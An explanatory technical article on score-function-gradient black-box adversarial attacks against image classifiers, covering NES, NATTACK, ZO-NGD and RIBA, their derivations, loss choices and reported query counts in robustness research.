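# Black-box adversarial attacks that search over a distribution of perturbations with score-function gradients

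## Black-box attacks and the idea of searching over a distribution

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "bagel" or "dog". An adversarial example is a slightly altered copy of an image that the classifier mislabels even though it labels the original correctly, and an attack is a procedure for finding one. Researchers build attacks mostly to test how robust a classifier is. Some attacks use the network's weights, but a black-box attack can use only the outputs the model returns for inputs the attacker chooses.

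One family of black-box attacks keeps a probability distribution over possible image perturbations instead of a single guess. The attack draws a batch of perturbations from the distribution, sends the altered images to the model, and uses the outputs to shift the distribution towards perturbations that came closer to causing an error. The update rule comes from reinforcement learning (the study of learning from rewards), where it is called the score-function gradient, or REINFORCE.

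### What the attacker wants

An image is a vector x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. For Inception-v3, the target of many early experiments, d = 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. The classifier computes a vector F(x) with one score for each of its K classes, usually probabilities that sum to 1, and its label C(x) is the class with the highest score. The correct label is y, and we assume that the model gets x right, so C(x) = y. *NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) follows the usual convention of leaving out images that the model already mislabels, since these need no attack.

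The altered image x′ has to stay close to x, and two definitions of "close" are common. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every x′ in which no coordinate differs from x by more than ε. The ℓ2 ball contains every x′ whose Euclidean distance from x is at most ε. The ℓ∞ limit lets an attack change every pixel slightly, while the ℓ2 limit lets it concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. The same radius is also a much stricter limit under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, but changing every coordinate by that amount moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √268,203, or about 26. Below, S is the set of valid images in whichever ball applies, and the perturbation is the difference x′ − x.

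An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives x′ any label other than y. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, so query counts for the two kinds are not directly comparable.

### Access and the counting of queries

A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can use back-propagation to compute how the class scores change with every pixel. A black-box attacker cannot do this but can still give the model inputs. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this from the "no-box" setting, where the attacker cannot query the model and can only attack another network and hope that the result transfers. Black-box attackers can also try this with a surrogate model, a network they have in full and train to resemble the target, but adversarial examples for the surrogate do not always fool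 the target, especially in targeted attacks.

A query is one input that the attacker sends to the model, together with the model's answer. In the standard setting, the answer contains the scores for all classes. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on a defence, uses the current names for the two main kinds of attack: "score-based" attacks use confidence scores, while "decision-based" attacks use only the predicted label.

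Queries take time or cost money, so an attack has a query budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines an attack as successful if, starting from a correctly classified image, it finds an adversarial example within a perturbation budget using at most n queries. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. Papers also report the mean or median number of queries per image, and the mean and median can differ a lot.

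Two versions of the same research show how far the mean and median query counts can differ. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) reports targeted attacks on Inception-v3 using 1,000 random images from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05, with 99.2% success and a mean of 24,780 queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports the same success rate for what looks like the same set-up, but gives a median of 11,550 queries. If the runs are comparable, a minority of images that needed many queries accounts for the gap. The mean also depends on how failures are counted. A success rate of 99.2% on 1,000 images leaves eight failures, and if each counted at the cap of one million queries, they would add 8,000 to the mean while barely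 changing the median.

The 2018 experiments also tested the attack by Ilyas and colleagues on models that return less information. When the model returned only its top label and that label's probability, the success rate fell to 93.6% and the median number of queries rose to 49,624. When it returned only the top label, the attack succeeded on 90% of a smaller set of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Most of what follows assumes that the model returns the full class scores.

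### The price of a gradient, one pixel at a time

A white-box attacker typically picks a loss f(x′), a number that is low when the model is close to the mistake the attacker wants, and follows its gradient downhill. The obvious way to copy this without the weights is to measure the gradient. Chen and colleagues do it with symmetric differences. For coordinate i, with e_i the vector that has a 1 in that position and 0 elsewhere,

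∂f/∂x_i ≈ [f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i)] / (2h),

where h is tiny (they use 0.0001). That takes two queries per coordinate, so one full gradient for an Inception-v3 image takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries. At ten milliseconds a query this comes to an hour and a half, for a single step of a descent that may need hundreds.

ZOO (zeroth order optimization, which uses only function values) therefore never computes the full gradient. It estimates the derivatives for 128 coordinates at a time and updates only those coordinates. On large images, it first searches over a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation, enlarged to full size, and later concentrates on the regions where the perturbation has changed most. These measures help, but each step still uses 256 queries to estimate only 128 derivatives. The coarse perturbation has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates, so each step covers about 4% of them, and a smaller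 share once the attack moves to a finer grid.

The ZOO paper notes that an attack usually does not need an accurate gradient. One well-known white-box method, for example, uses only the sign of each component. The attacker just needs a direction in which the loss falls, and querying one pixel at a time is a wasteful way to find one. If each query instead perturbs all the pixels at once in a random direction, each answer carries a little information about all of them. That information is noisy because a single number cannot show which pixels were responsible, and averaging over a batch only partly solves this. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries for an entire targeted attack, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one complete gradient coordinate by coordinate.

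### Two optimisation problems

Random directions can pass for a mere trick for estimating gradients. They also fit a different problem from the one above, and Li and colleagues set the two side by side. The first looks for a point:

minimise f(x′) over x′ in S.

The second looks for a distribution. Let π(x′|θ) be a probability density on S with adjustable parameters θ, for instance the centre of a bell curve whose samples a further step maps into S. This is the search distribution, and the problem becomes

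minimise J(θ) = E[f(x′)], where x′ is a draw from π(·|θ).

The smoothed objective J is the average loss of a candidate drawn from the distribution. J can never go below the smallest value of f on S, because an average is never lower than the smallest value being averaged. The advantage of minimizing J instead of f is that J can be smooth where f is not.

For example, suppose that in one dimension f equals 1 to the left of a threshold a and 0 to the right of it, as it would if the attacker learned only whether the model was right. The slope of f is zero everywhere except at the jump, so an attacker to the left of a can't use it to choose a direction. If the attacker instead draws x′ from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and we ignore the boundary of S, the expected loss is the probability of landing left of the threshold, J(μ) = Φ((a − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution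 function of the standard normal. J has a negative slope at every μ, so the attacker can always lower the expected loss by increasing μ. Far from a, however, the slope is tiny and a finite batch may contain no sample that crosses the threshold, so smoothing mainly helps an attacker who is within a few σ of a region of lower loss.

Li and colleagues also say that once the expected loss J(θ) is small, a sample from the distribution is likely adversarial, but how likely depends on the loss and the number of classes, K. They introduce the problem with a loss equal to the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the model still labels x′ correctly, this is the largest of K class probabilities that sum to 1, so it is at least 1/K. By Markov's inequality, the share of samples that the model still gets right is then at most K × J(θ). For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set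 of small images, J = 0.01 means that at least nine samples in ten are adversarial. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the same J gives no guarantee, although most samples may still be adversarial.

### One round of the search

The attack draws a batch of b candidates from the current search distribution and queries the model once with each. It computes a loss from each output and multiplies that loss by the gradient, with respect to θ, of the candidate's log-density. The average of these b products estimates the gradient of J without requiring any derivative of the model. The attack moves θ a small step against this estimate, which tends to make low-loss perturbations more probable and high-loss ones less so, and then draws a new batch from the updated distribution. It stops at the first candidate that fools the model, or when the query budget runs out. A budget of 10,000 queries with b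 = 50 allows at most 200 rounds, and larger batches give better estimates but leave fewer rounds.

Statisticians call the gradient of the log-density in that recipe, ∇θ log π(x′|θ), the score function. It is unrelated to class scores, but a "score-based attack" is one that uses class scores, whether or not it also uses a score function. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses the phrase in this sense. It also uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and in the diffusion literature "score" means the gradient of a log-density with respect to the image. Below, "class scores" always means the attacked model's outputs, and "score function" always means the gradient with respect to θ.

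### Where the method came from

The update predates adversarial examples. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks whose units produce random outputs and then receive a reward. His rule changes each weight by the product of a step size, the reward minus a baseline, and the derivative of the log-probability of the output the unit produced. He called the last factor the "characteristic eligibility" and the class of rules REINFORCE, an acronym for the formula. His main theorem is that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward. Williams noted that the results apply to any learner that draws its outputs from an adjustable distribution. A search distribution over perturbations is about the simplest such learner, since it has no input.

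Evolution strategies, a family of optimisation methods dating from the 1960s, supplied the idea of searching with a population of candidates. The older methods kept the best candidates in each generation and discarded the rest. *Natural Evolution Strategies*, a 2008 conference paper by Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, used all of them to estimate a gradient of the expected result. The journal article of the same name (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2014) credits such "search gradients" to work by Berny in 2000 and 2001. The natural gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the distribution itself, rather than how much it changes the distribution's parameters. The 2014 article shows that this matters when the algorithm learns the distribution's width as well as its centre, because plain gradient steps grow as the width shrinks, until they throw the search off the optimum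 it had nearly found.

In this form the method needed far too many samples to be practical for images. The 2008 algorithm learned a full covariance matrix, which required at least 1 + n + n² samples per generation in n dimensions. That is 241 samples for the paper's 15-dimensional test functions and about 72 billion for an Inception-v3 image. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, simplified the method enough to optimize the parameters of neural networks. They used a Gaussian with the same fixed width σ in every direction, learned only its centre, and drew the noise in mirrored pairs. With these choices, the natural gradient of the centre is σ² times the ordinary gradient, so both point in the same direction. Salimans and colleagues also list other names for the resulting estimator, including simultaneous perturbation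 stochastic approximation and zero-order gradient estimation, which is why the same formula appears in papers that don't mention evolution.

In December 2017, a preprint by Ilyas and colleagues brought this version to adversarial examples, searching over the image instead of the network's parameters. They reported needing two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. Their attack averaged 24,780 queries, so even a hundredfold saving implies about 2.5 million for the older methods, which fits their statement that those needed millions. The attack, usually called NES after natural evolution strategies, still moves a single image and uses the distribution to decide where to move it. Two years later, NATTACK instead learned the distribution itself.

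The two common ways to use class scores are now gradient estimation and random search, which tries a change and keeps it if the loss goes down. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) divides the field this way. NES remains a standard point of comparison, but newer methods are often designed to beat Square Attack, a random search. One example is *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), which returns to reinforcement learning for a more elaborate algorithm and reports significantly fewer queries than Square Attack on CIFAR-10.

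## The score-function gradient

An attacker searching over a distribution of perturbations needs the gradient of the average loss J(θ) with respect to the distribution's parameters θ, but can only measure the loss of one candidate at a time. Differentiating the loss itself would require the network's weights, which the attacker doesn't have. But the attacker chose the search distribution, so its formula is known and can be differentiated. A short calculation shows that this derivative and the measured losses are enough to estimate the gradient of J(θ).

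### Deriving the identity

Write z for a candidate image drawn from the search distribution (x′ so far). J(θ) is the integral of the loss times the density. The first step is to move the gradient with respect to θ inside that integral:

∇θ J(θ) = ∫ f(z) ∇θ π(z|θ) dz.

There it acts only on the density, because f(z) doesn't depend on θ: changing θ changes how often the attack draws a given image, but not how the model answers that image. This integral is still useless to an attacker, who would have to know f at every z. But the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the value, so the gradient of the density equals the density times the gradient of its logarithm. With that substitution, the density is back in the integral as a weight, and the integral becomes an average over draws from π:

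∇θ J(θ) = E[f(z) ∇θ log π(z|θ)].

An attacker can estimate an average by sampling:

ĝ = (1/b) Σ f(z_i) ∇θ log π(z_i|θ), with z_1, …, z_b drawn from π(·|θ).

Wierstra and colleagues call the step through the logarithm the "log-likelihood trick", and the attack papers repeat their derivation almost symbol for symbol. The trick is older than REINFORCE. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to estimate the gradient of an average, traces it to several groups in the 1960s, including one designing nuclear reactors.

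The derivation does not require differentiating f. The function enters only as a number that multiplies the score function, so it may have jumps, be flat over large regions, or come from a program that nobody can inspect.

The score function has mean zero, since setting f = 1 in the identity makes J equal to 1 for every θ and its gradient 0. ∇θ J is therefore the covariance between the loss and the score function. If one component of the score tends to be positive when the loss is high, J increases with the corresponding parameter, so the attack should decrease that parameter. The zero mean also implies that subtracting a constant baseline from every loss does not change the expected gradient estimate.

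### When the exchange is allowed

Only the first step needs justifying, since a derivative and an integral cannot always be swapped. The 2019 survey gives three conditions that together suffice. The density must be continuously differentiable in θ, the product of loss and density must be integrable over z and differentiable in θ, and a single integrable function of z must bound the size of f(z) ∇θ π(z|θ) for all θ. The bound only needs to hold for θ near its current value, because a derivative depends only on nearby values. A Gaussian search distribution with σ > 0 and a loss between 0 and 1, such as a class probability, meet all three conditions, even if the loss is discontinuous.

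The conditions fail when θ determines which candidates are possible. The survey's example is a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to θ with the loss f(z) = z. The average loss is θ/2, so the true slope is 1/2. The density is 1/θ and the derivative of its logarithm is −1/θ, so the estimate, z × (−1/θ), averages −1/2. It has the wrong sign, and more samples will not correct it.

Attacks could easily run into this problem because the ℓ∞ ball is a box, and a uniform distribution looks like a natural way to search a box. Suppose the attacker draws z uniformly from the interval between μ − r and μ + r and wants to learn μ. Inside the interval the density doesn't change with μ, so the score is 0 at every sample and every gradient estimate is 0. The true slope of the expected value of f is [f(μ + r) − f(μ − r)] / (2r), which depends only on the values of f at the two endpoints.

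The usual solution is to draw from a distribution with unbounded support, such as a Gaussian, and then map the sample into the allowed set. The identity still holds as long as the attacker evaluates the score at the sample before mapping it. The mapping then counts as part of the loss, and the derivation only requires being able to evaluate the loss.

### Scores for common distributions

For a Gaussian with mean μ and the same width σ in all d directions, the log-density is

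log π(z|μ, σ) = −d log σ − ‖z − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant,

and the first two rows of the table below follow by differentiating it. The other rows come from the corresponding formulas for other families.

| Search distribution | Parameter | Score function |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | mean μ | (z − μ)/σ² |
| Gaussian | width σ | (‖z − μ‖² − dσ²)/σ³ |
| Laplace with scale s | centre μ | sign(z − μ)/s |
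| Bernoulli, z = 0 or 1 | probability p of a 1 | (z − p)/(p(1 − p)) |
| Bernoulli, p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) | logit a | z − p |
| Categorical, softmax of logits a_k | logit a_k | (1 if z = k, otherwise 0) − p_k |

The score for the mean points from the centre to the sample. When the attack steps against the gradient, a high-loss sample therefore pushes the centre away from itself, pushing harder the higher the loss. The score for the width is positive when the squared distance ‖z − μ‖² exceeds its expected value, dσ², and negative when it is smaller. If the far samples have the lower losses, the attack widens its search.

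A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, note that its score needs only the sign of each coordinate of the noise, and that any distribution will do if its log-density has a derivative with respect to its parameters. (The Laplace log-density has a kink at its centre, but a sample lands exactly there with probability zero.)

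Bernoulli and categorical distributions suit discrete choices, such as whether to raise or lower the brightness of an image patch by a fixed amount. Integrals become sums, and the identity is otherwise unchanged. In the logit form of the Bernoulli update, if a draw of z = 1 gives a high loss, its term in the estimate is the loss times 1 − p. This term is positive, so the step lowers the logit a and makes z = 1 less likely next time.

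### A step-shaped loss at different widths

Take the step-shaped loss of the previous section, now 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, and start the search from μ = 0. The ordinary derivative of the loss there is 0, but the average loss, Φ((1 − μ)/σ), has the slope

dJ/dμ = −φ(1/σ)/σ,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 1 that is −0.24.

The attacker can estimate this slope from a batch of samples even though each answer is either 0 or 1. Suppose the attacker draws four samples with σ = 1 and gets −0.9, 0.3, 1.4 and −0.2. The losses are 1, 1, 0 and 1. The score for the mean is z here, so the four products are −0.9, 0.3, 0 and −0.2, and their average is −0.2. The attacker steps in the opposite direction, which moves μ right, towards the threshold. Another four samples could have given a positive number, but the average over many batches is −0.24.

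The slope depends heavily on the width:

| σ | Share of samples past the threshold | dJ/dμ at μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 0.16 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about −8 × 10⁻²² |

At σ = 0.1 the threshold is ten standard deviations away. The slope still has the correct sign, but the attacker would need about 10²³ queries to expect a single sample beyond the threshold. Until one arrives, every loss is 1 and the estimate is pure noise (or exactly zero, with a suitable baseline). The choice of σ therefore determines whether the search can detect a distant boundary. The slope is steepest when σ equals the distance to the threshold. It flattens again at larger σ, because the distribution covers both sides so broadly that moving its centre has little effect on the expected loss.

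A Gaussian sample with σ = 0.01 in each of the 268,203 coordinates of an Inception-v3 input lies about 5.2 from the centre in Euclidean distance, but its displacement along any fixed direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01. If the boundary is a flat surface at distance 0.1, it is ten standard deviations away, which is the case in the last row of the table. Nearly all of the sample's displacement is parallel to the boundary.

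This matters most when the loss is flat around the current image, as it is when the model returns only a label. A loss built from class scores usually has a nonzero slope at μ, so samples from a narrow distribution can be used to estimate it even if none of them reach the decision boundary.

### Which gradient the batch estimates

The expected value of ĝ is exactly ∇θ J for any batch size and any σ, so Ilyas and colleagues describe their method as an unbiased gradient estimator. It is unbiased for the gradient of J, which generally differs from the gradient of f at the centre of the distribution.

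The difference is easiest to see after a substitution. Write a Gaussian sample as z = μ + σu, where u is standard normal noise. The score for the mean is then u/σ, and one term of the estimate becomes

f(z) (z − μ)/σ² = f(μ + σu) u / σ.

*Derivative-free global minimization for a class of multiple minima problems* (2020) makes the same substitution in the other direction. The right-hand side belongs to a separate tradition, Gaussian smoothing, which replaces f with its average under Gaussian noise and applies gradient descent to that average. Its standard reference is *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* by Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), although *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) notes that the idea already appears in a 1987 textbook by Polyak. This literature and the ZOO paper call such methods "zeroth-order". Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How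 to Look Inside the Black Box*, contrast them with first-order methods, which also receive the gradient.

Since the noise u has mean zero, subtracting f(μ) changes nothing on average, and the term turns into a finite difference along a random direction:

[f(μ + σu) − f(μ)] u / σ, or, with mirrored samples, [f(μ + σu) − f(μ − σu)] u / (2σ).

*Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) presents both versions as ways to reduce the noise of the one-sample form. If f is differentiable, each tends to the slope of f along u, multiplied by u, as σ shrinks. The average of that product over all u is the ordinary gradient of f. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe their estimator as finite differences on a random Gaussian basis. So the REINFORCE formula for a Gaussian mean and the random-direction finite difference have the same expectation.

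At any σ above zero there is a bias, and *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) defines it as the gap between the gradient of the smoothed function and that of the original. Three one-dimensional cases show how it behaves:

- For f(z) = z², the smoothed loss is μ² + σ². The extra term is constant in μ, so the gradient is 2μ with or without smoothing.
- For f(z) = z³, the smoothed loss is μ³ + 3μσ², with slope 3μ² + 3σ². At μ = 0 the original is level, but the smoothed version has a slope of 3σ².
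- For a ripple cos(2πz/λ) of wavelength λ, smoothing multiplies the ripple by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). At σ = λ/10 about 82% of it survives, and at σ = λ/2 less than 1%.

The bias helps in the ripple example. The exact slope at a point is of little use to an attacker trying to move an image across a decision boundary if that slope reverses a short distance away, and averaging over a wider region shows the broader trend. But averaging can also make J differ from f. *Subdifferentially polynomially bounded functions and Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order optimization* (2024) bounds the difference by a multiple of σ. In the simplest case, where the slope of f never exceeds L, the bound is Lσ√d, and √d is about 518 for an Inception-v3 image. The difference is far smaller than this worst-case bound if f is nearly linear around μ, because the increases and decreases in f cancel in the average.

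Nesterov and Spokoiny prove that their random schemes usually need at most n times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. Each random iteration takes a couple of queries, while estimating a full gradient one coordinate at a time takes 2n queries per step. The bound on total queries is therefore of the same order for both methods, so it doesn't show a saving from random directions. The guarantee also covers convex functions (bowl-shaped, without separate local minima), and the loss of a neural network is not convex. The low query count of the attack by Ilyas and colleagues therefore doesn't follow from the theorem. It is an empirical fact about image classifiers and about how little progress an attack needs.

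Ilyas and colleagues also modify the unbiased estimate, keeping only the sign of each coordinate and moving every pixel by the same amount. The average step is then no longer proportional to ∇J, but if the noise in the estimate is symmetric, each pixel is still more likely to move the right way than the wrong way.

### Why not differentiate through the sample

The substitution z = μ + σu suggests a second way to get the gradient. The noise u doesn't depend on μ, so one can write J(μ) = E[f(μ + σu)] and differentiate inside the average:

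∇μ J = E[∇f(μ + σu)],

where ∇f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This is the reparameterisation gradient, also called the pathwise gradient. When f is differentiable and doesn't grow too fast, integration by parts shows that it equals E[f(μ + σu) u]/σ, so the two methods agree on average. The pathwise version is often much less noisy, and *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* cites a bound on its variance for Gaussians that doesn't grow with the dimension.

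A black-box attacker can't use the pathwise estimator because computing ∇f requires back-propagation through the attacked network. The estimator would also fail on the step-shaped loss even with full access. There ∇f is 0 at every sample, so the estimate is always 0, while the true slope of J at σ = 1 is −0.24. That slope comes entirely from samples crossing the jump, which differentiating f at the samples misses. The score-function estimator captures the crossing because it compares the losses of different samples instead of differentiating each loss.

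Du and colleagues compute the score-function gradient, since their formula multiplies the loss by the noise. Their term "local reparameterization trick" can mislead, because it refers only to drawing the samples as μ + σu.

### The natural gradient

The "natural" in natural evolution strategies refers to a correction that Wierstra and colleagues apply to ∇θ J. An ordinary gradient step is the steepest one for a given Euclidean change in θ, but Euclidean distance in θ is an odd measure of how much a distribution changes. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by 0.1 hardly matters if σ = 1, but moves it a full standard deviation if σ = 0.1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, reflects this difference. For two Gaussians with the same σ, it equals ‖Δμ‖²/(2σ²), which is 0.005 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

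The natural gradient is the steepest direction for a given small divergence instead. For a small step Δθ the divergence is approximately ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, where

F = E[∇θ log π(z|θ) ∇θ log π(z|θ)ᵀ]

is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance of the score function. Maximising the change in J under that constraint gives a step proportional to F⁻¹ ∇θ J. The formula is not confined to continuous distributions, and *Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) starts from the same one to search over whole numbers.

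For a Gaussian whose width is fixed and equal in all directions, the factor σ² from the previous section now takes one line to derive. The score for the mean is u/σ and the covariance of u is the identity matrix I, so F = I/σ² and

F⁻¹ ∇μ J = σ² ∇μ J.

The learning rate can include this factor. The attack by Ilyas and colleagues, known as the NES attack, takes the sign of the gradient, which discards the factor, so it runs exactly as it would with the ordinary gradient.

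A similar calculation shows why the correction matters when the attack also learns σ. In one dimension, the plain update from a single sample is proportional to f(z)u/σ for the mean and f(z)(u² − 1)/σ for the width, and both grow without bound as σ goes to zero. The Fisher matrix entries are 1/σ² for the mean and 2/σ² for the width. Dividing by them gives steps proportional to σf(z)u and σf(z)(u² − 1)/2, which shrink along with the distribution. A general covariance matrix takes more algebra, but *Mirror Natural Evolution Strategies* (2019) notes that the Fisher matrix of a Gaussian is known in closed form. With this formula, the attacker doesn't need to estimate F from samples, and an estimate from a few dozen samples in 268,203 dimensions would have no inverse.

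### Fisher information from the classifier's own outputs

If the natural gradient of the search distribution adds nothing at fixed σ, the attacked model may still provide useful curvature. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach. A classifier's output is a probability distribution over labels, with the perturbation δ as its parameter, and the paper's Fisher matrix measures how fast that distribution changes with δ. The paper's method, ZO-NGD, uses R + 1 queries per update, one at the current image and R around it, with R = 40 in most experiments. From the results, it estimates both the gradient of the loss and ŝ, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label, without extra queries for ŝ.

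The full Fisher matrix for an ImageNet image would have about 72 billion entries. Zhao and colleagues replace it with F̂ = ŝŝᵀ + γI, where γ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The inverse has a simple form, and the program never has to store it. The inverse multiplies the part of the loss gradient along ŝ by 1/(‖ŝ‖² + γ) and the part perpendicular to ŝ by 1/γ. With their γ of 0.01 and, say, ‖ŝ‖² = 0.09, the factors are 10 and 100. The method thus takes relatively short steps in the direction where the correct label's log-probability is most sensitive, and longer steps in other directions.

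Zhao and colleagues compared ZO-NGD with the released code of the NES attack, using untargeted attacks on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also ran a white-box comparison with exact gradients, where "projected descent" is the usual first-order attack and each query is a forward and a backward pass. The figures are mean queries per successful attack, with the success rate in brackets for the black-box runs.

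| Data set | NES | ZO-NGD | Exact gradients, projected descent | Exact gradients, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,243 (98.2%) | 523 (98.7%) | 4.88 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 417 (98.9%) | 131 (99.2%) | 4.21 | 2.06 |
| ImageNet | 1,325 (94.6%) | 582 (97%) | 5.62 | 2.20 |

The reduction in queries is a factor of two to three throughout, and it also appeared on a second architecture for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The absolute counts are far below the 11,550 queries of the targeted NES attack, but the task was much easier, since any wrong label counted and the ℓ∞ radius on ImageNet was 0.2 instead of 0.05. The tests also bear on width. When Zhao and colleagues varied the length of their random probes from 0.01 to 1 on ImageNet, the mean stayed between 582 and 626 queries. Their algorithm draws directions of length 1, so even the longest probe changes a typical coordinate by only about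 0.002. Over that range, at least, a loss made from log-probabilities behaves quite differently from the step.

It is harder to tell how much of the saving is due to Fisher information. A similar factor appears with exact gradients, so the gain seems to come from the update and not from better gradient estimates. But besides using the matrix, the ZO-NGD update differs from the NES update in not reducing the gradient to signs, and a better step length alone could explain some of the difference. The matrix also doesn't always change the direction. If the loss were only the log-probability of the correct label, its estimated gradient would be ŝ, and multiplying ŝ by F̂⁻¹ would only rescale it. The direction changes because the loss Zhao and colleagues use also contains the log-probability of the strongest wrong label.

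The paper's argument for the approximation is also weak. The exact matrix is a sum over all labels, weighted by probability, and the approximation keeps only the correct label's term because that label usually has most of the probability. But when a label's probability is near 1, its log-probability barely changes with the input. With two classes and 99% on the correct one, the term kept is 99 times smaller than the term dropped. Both terms point in the same direction in that example, so dropping one changes only the scale, which γ and the learning rate can partly compensate for. With many classes, the directions can differ as well. The query counts are a solid result for these models and settings, but the explanation based on the geometry of the label distribution is plausible at best.

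## Turning the model's answers into a loss

The score-function estimator needs one number from each query, but a classifier may return a vector of class scores, only the highest score, or only a label. The attacker chooses how to turn this output into the loss f, which should fall as the image gets closer to causing the intended mistake. This choice can greatly affect how much a batch of queries helps the attacker find an image that fools the model, even between losses that count the same images as successes.

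### From class scores to a number

The model gives class k probability p_k at the altered image x′. The simplest loss for an untargeted attack is the probability of the correct class y, f = p_y, but no single threshold on p_y separates successful attacks from failed ones. With 1,000 classes, an image at p_y = 0.4 fools the model if some other class has probability 0.45, but not if the other 999 classes share the remaining 0.6 evenly.

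A margin compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

f = log p_y − max_{k≠y} log p_k.

This margin is positive while the model is right, zero at the decision boundary and negative once the model is wrong. The idea comes from a white-box attack that Carlini and Wagner published in 2017. As Chen and colleagues explain, that attack uses the logits, the raw scores z_k that the network's final softmax step converts into probabilities p_k, while a black-box attacker sees only the probabilities. The attacker can still compute the same margin from them. Since p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), the denominators cancel when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so log p_y − log p_k equals z_y − z_k.

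The usual version of this loss also has a floor at −κ, so f stops falling once the wrong class leads by κ. A large κ produces examples that the model confidently misclassifies. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* omits κ because its attack, RIBA, stops at the first misclassified image.

For a targeted attack with target class t, the margin becomes

f = max_{k≠t} log p_k − log p_t,

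which is negative only when the target is the top class. Ilyas and colleagues use something simpler in their targeted attacks, the probability p_t itself, which the attack tries to raise.

### When the probabilities barely move

Suppose only two classes matter, so p_y depends only on the logit margin m = z_y − z_k. The table shows how much p_y falls when a perturbation lowers the margin by 0.1.

| Margin m | p_y | Fall in p_y when m falls by 0.1 |
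|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000005 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.025 |

The log-probability margin falls by 0.1 in every row of the table, but this same progress towards the boundary changes the probability p_y about 5,000 times less in the top row than in the bottom row. Taking the logarithm of p_y alone would not help, because the logarithm is almost a straight line near 1. At m = 10, log p_y also changes by only 0.000005. Nearly all of the change in the margin comes from the wrong class, whose log-probability rises from about −10 to −9.9.

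A small scale alone does not hurt the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, because its sign step discards any constant factor. Its search distribution is also so narrow (σ = 0.001) that p_t is likely to be close to a linear function of log p_t, so using either as the loss gives nearly the same direction. An attack can therefore make progress even when the target probability starts close to zero.

The scale matters when it varies within a batch. Four samples with margins of 10, 9, 8 and 1 have p_y of 0.99995, 0.99988, 0.99966 and 0.73. If the loss is the probability, with a baseline subtracted, the first three samples have almost the same loss, and the estimate contains little information except that the fourth direction was good. Using the margin as the loss preserves the differences among the first three. However, taking the logarithm can't recover digits that the model didn't return. If the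 model rounds its answers to four decimals, a wrong class at m = 10 is reported as having probability 0.0000, whose logarithm is undefined.

With more than two classes, the losses can also point in different directions. The gradient of p_y with respect to the image is

∇p_y = p_y Σ_{k≠y} p_k (∇z_y − ∇z_k),

a mixture of the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. The margin follows only the strongest wrong class. It has a kink wherever that class changes, but this does no harm to an estimator that never differentiates the loss.

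### What the logarithm was worth in one experiment

RIBA uses the log-probability margin as a reward, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. The RIBA paper includes an ablation that removes the logarithm and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. It used 200 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) and three random seeds. Removing the logarithm raised the mean number of queries from 107 to 579 and lowered the success rate from 100% to 99%. These means include only successful attacks. Counting each failure at the cap of 10,000 queries would raise the 579 to roughly 670.

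The other settings in the ablation mattered less. A poor target entropy, which controls how random the search stays, raised the mean to 306. Changing the number of random starting samples or of policy updates per query left it between 107 and 120.

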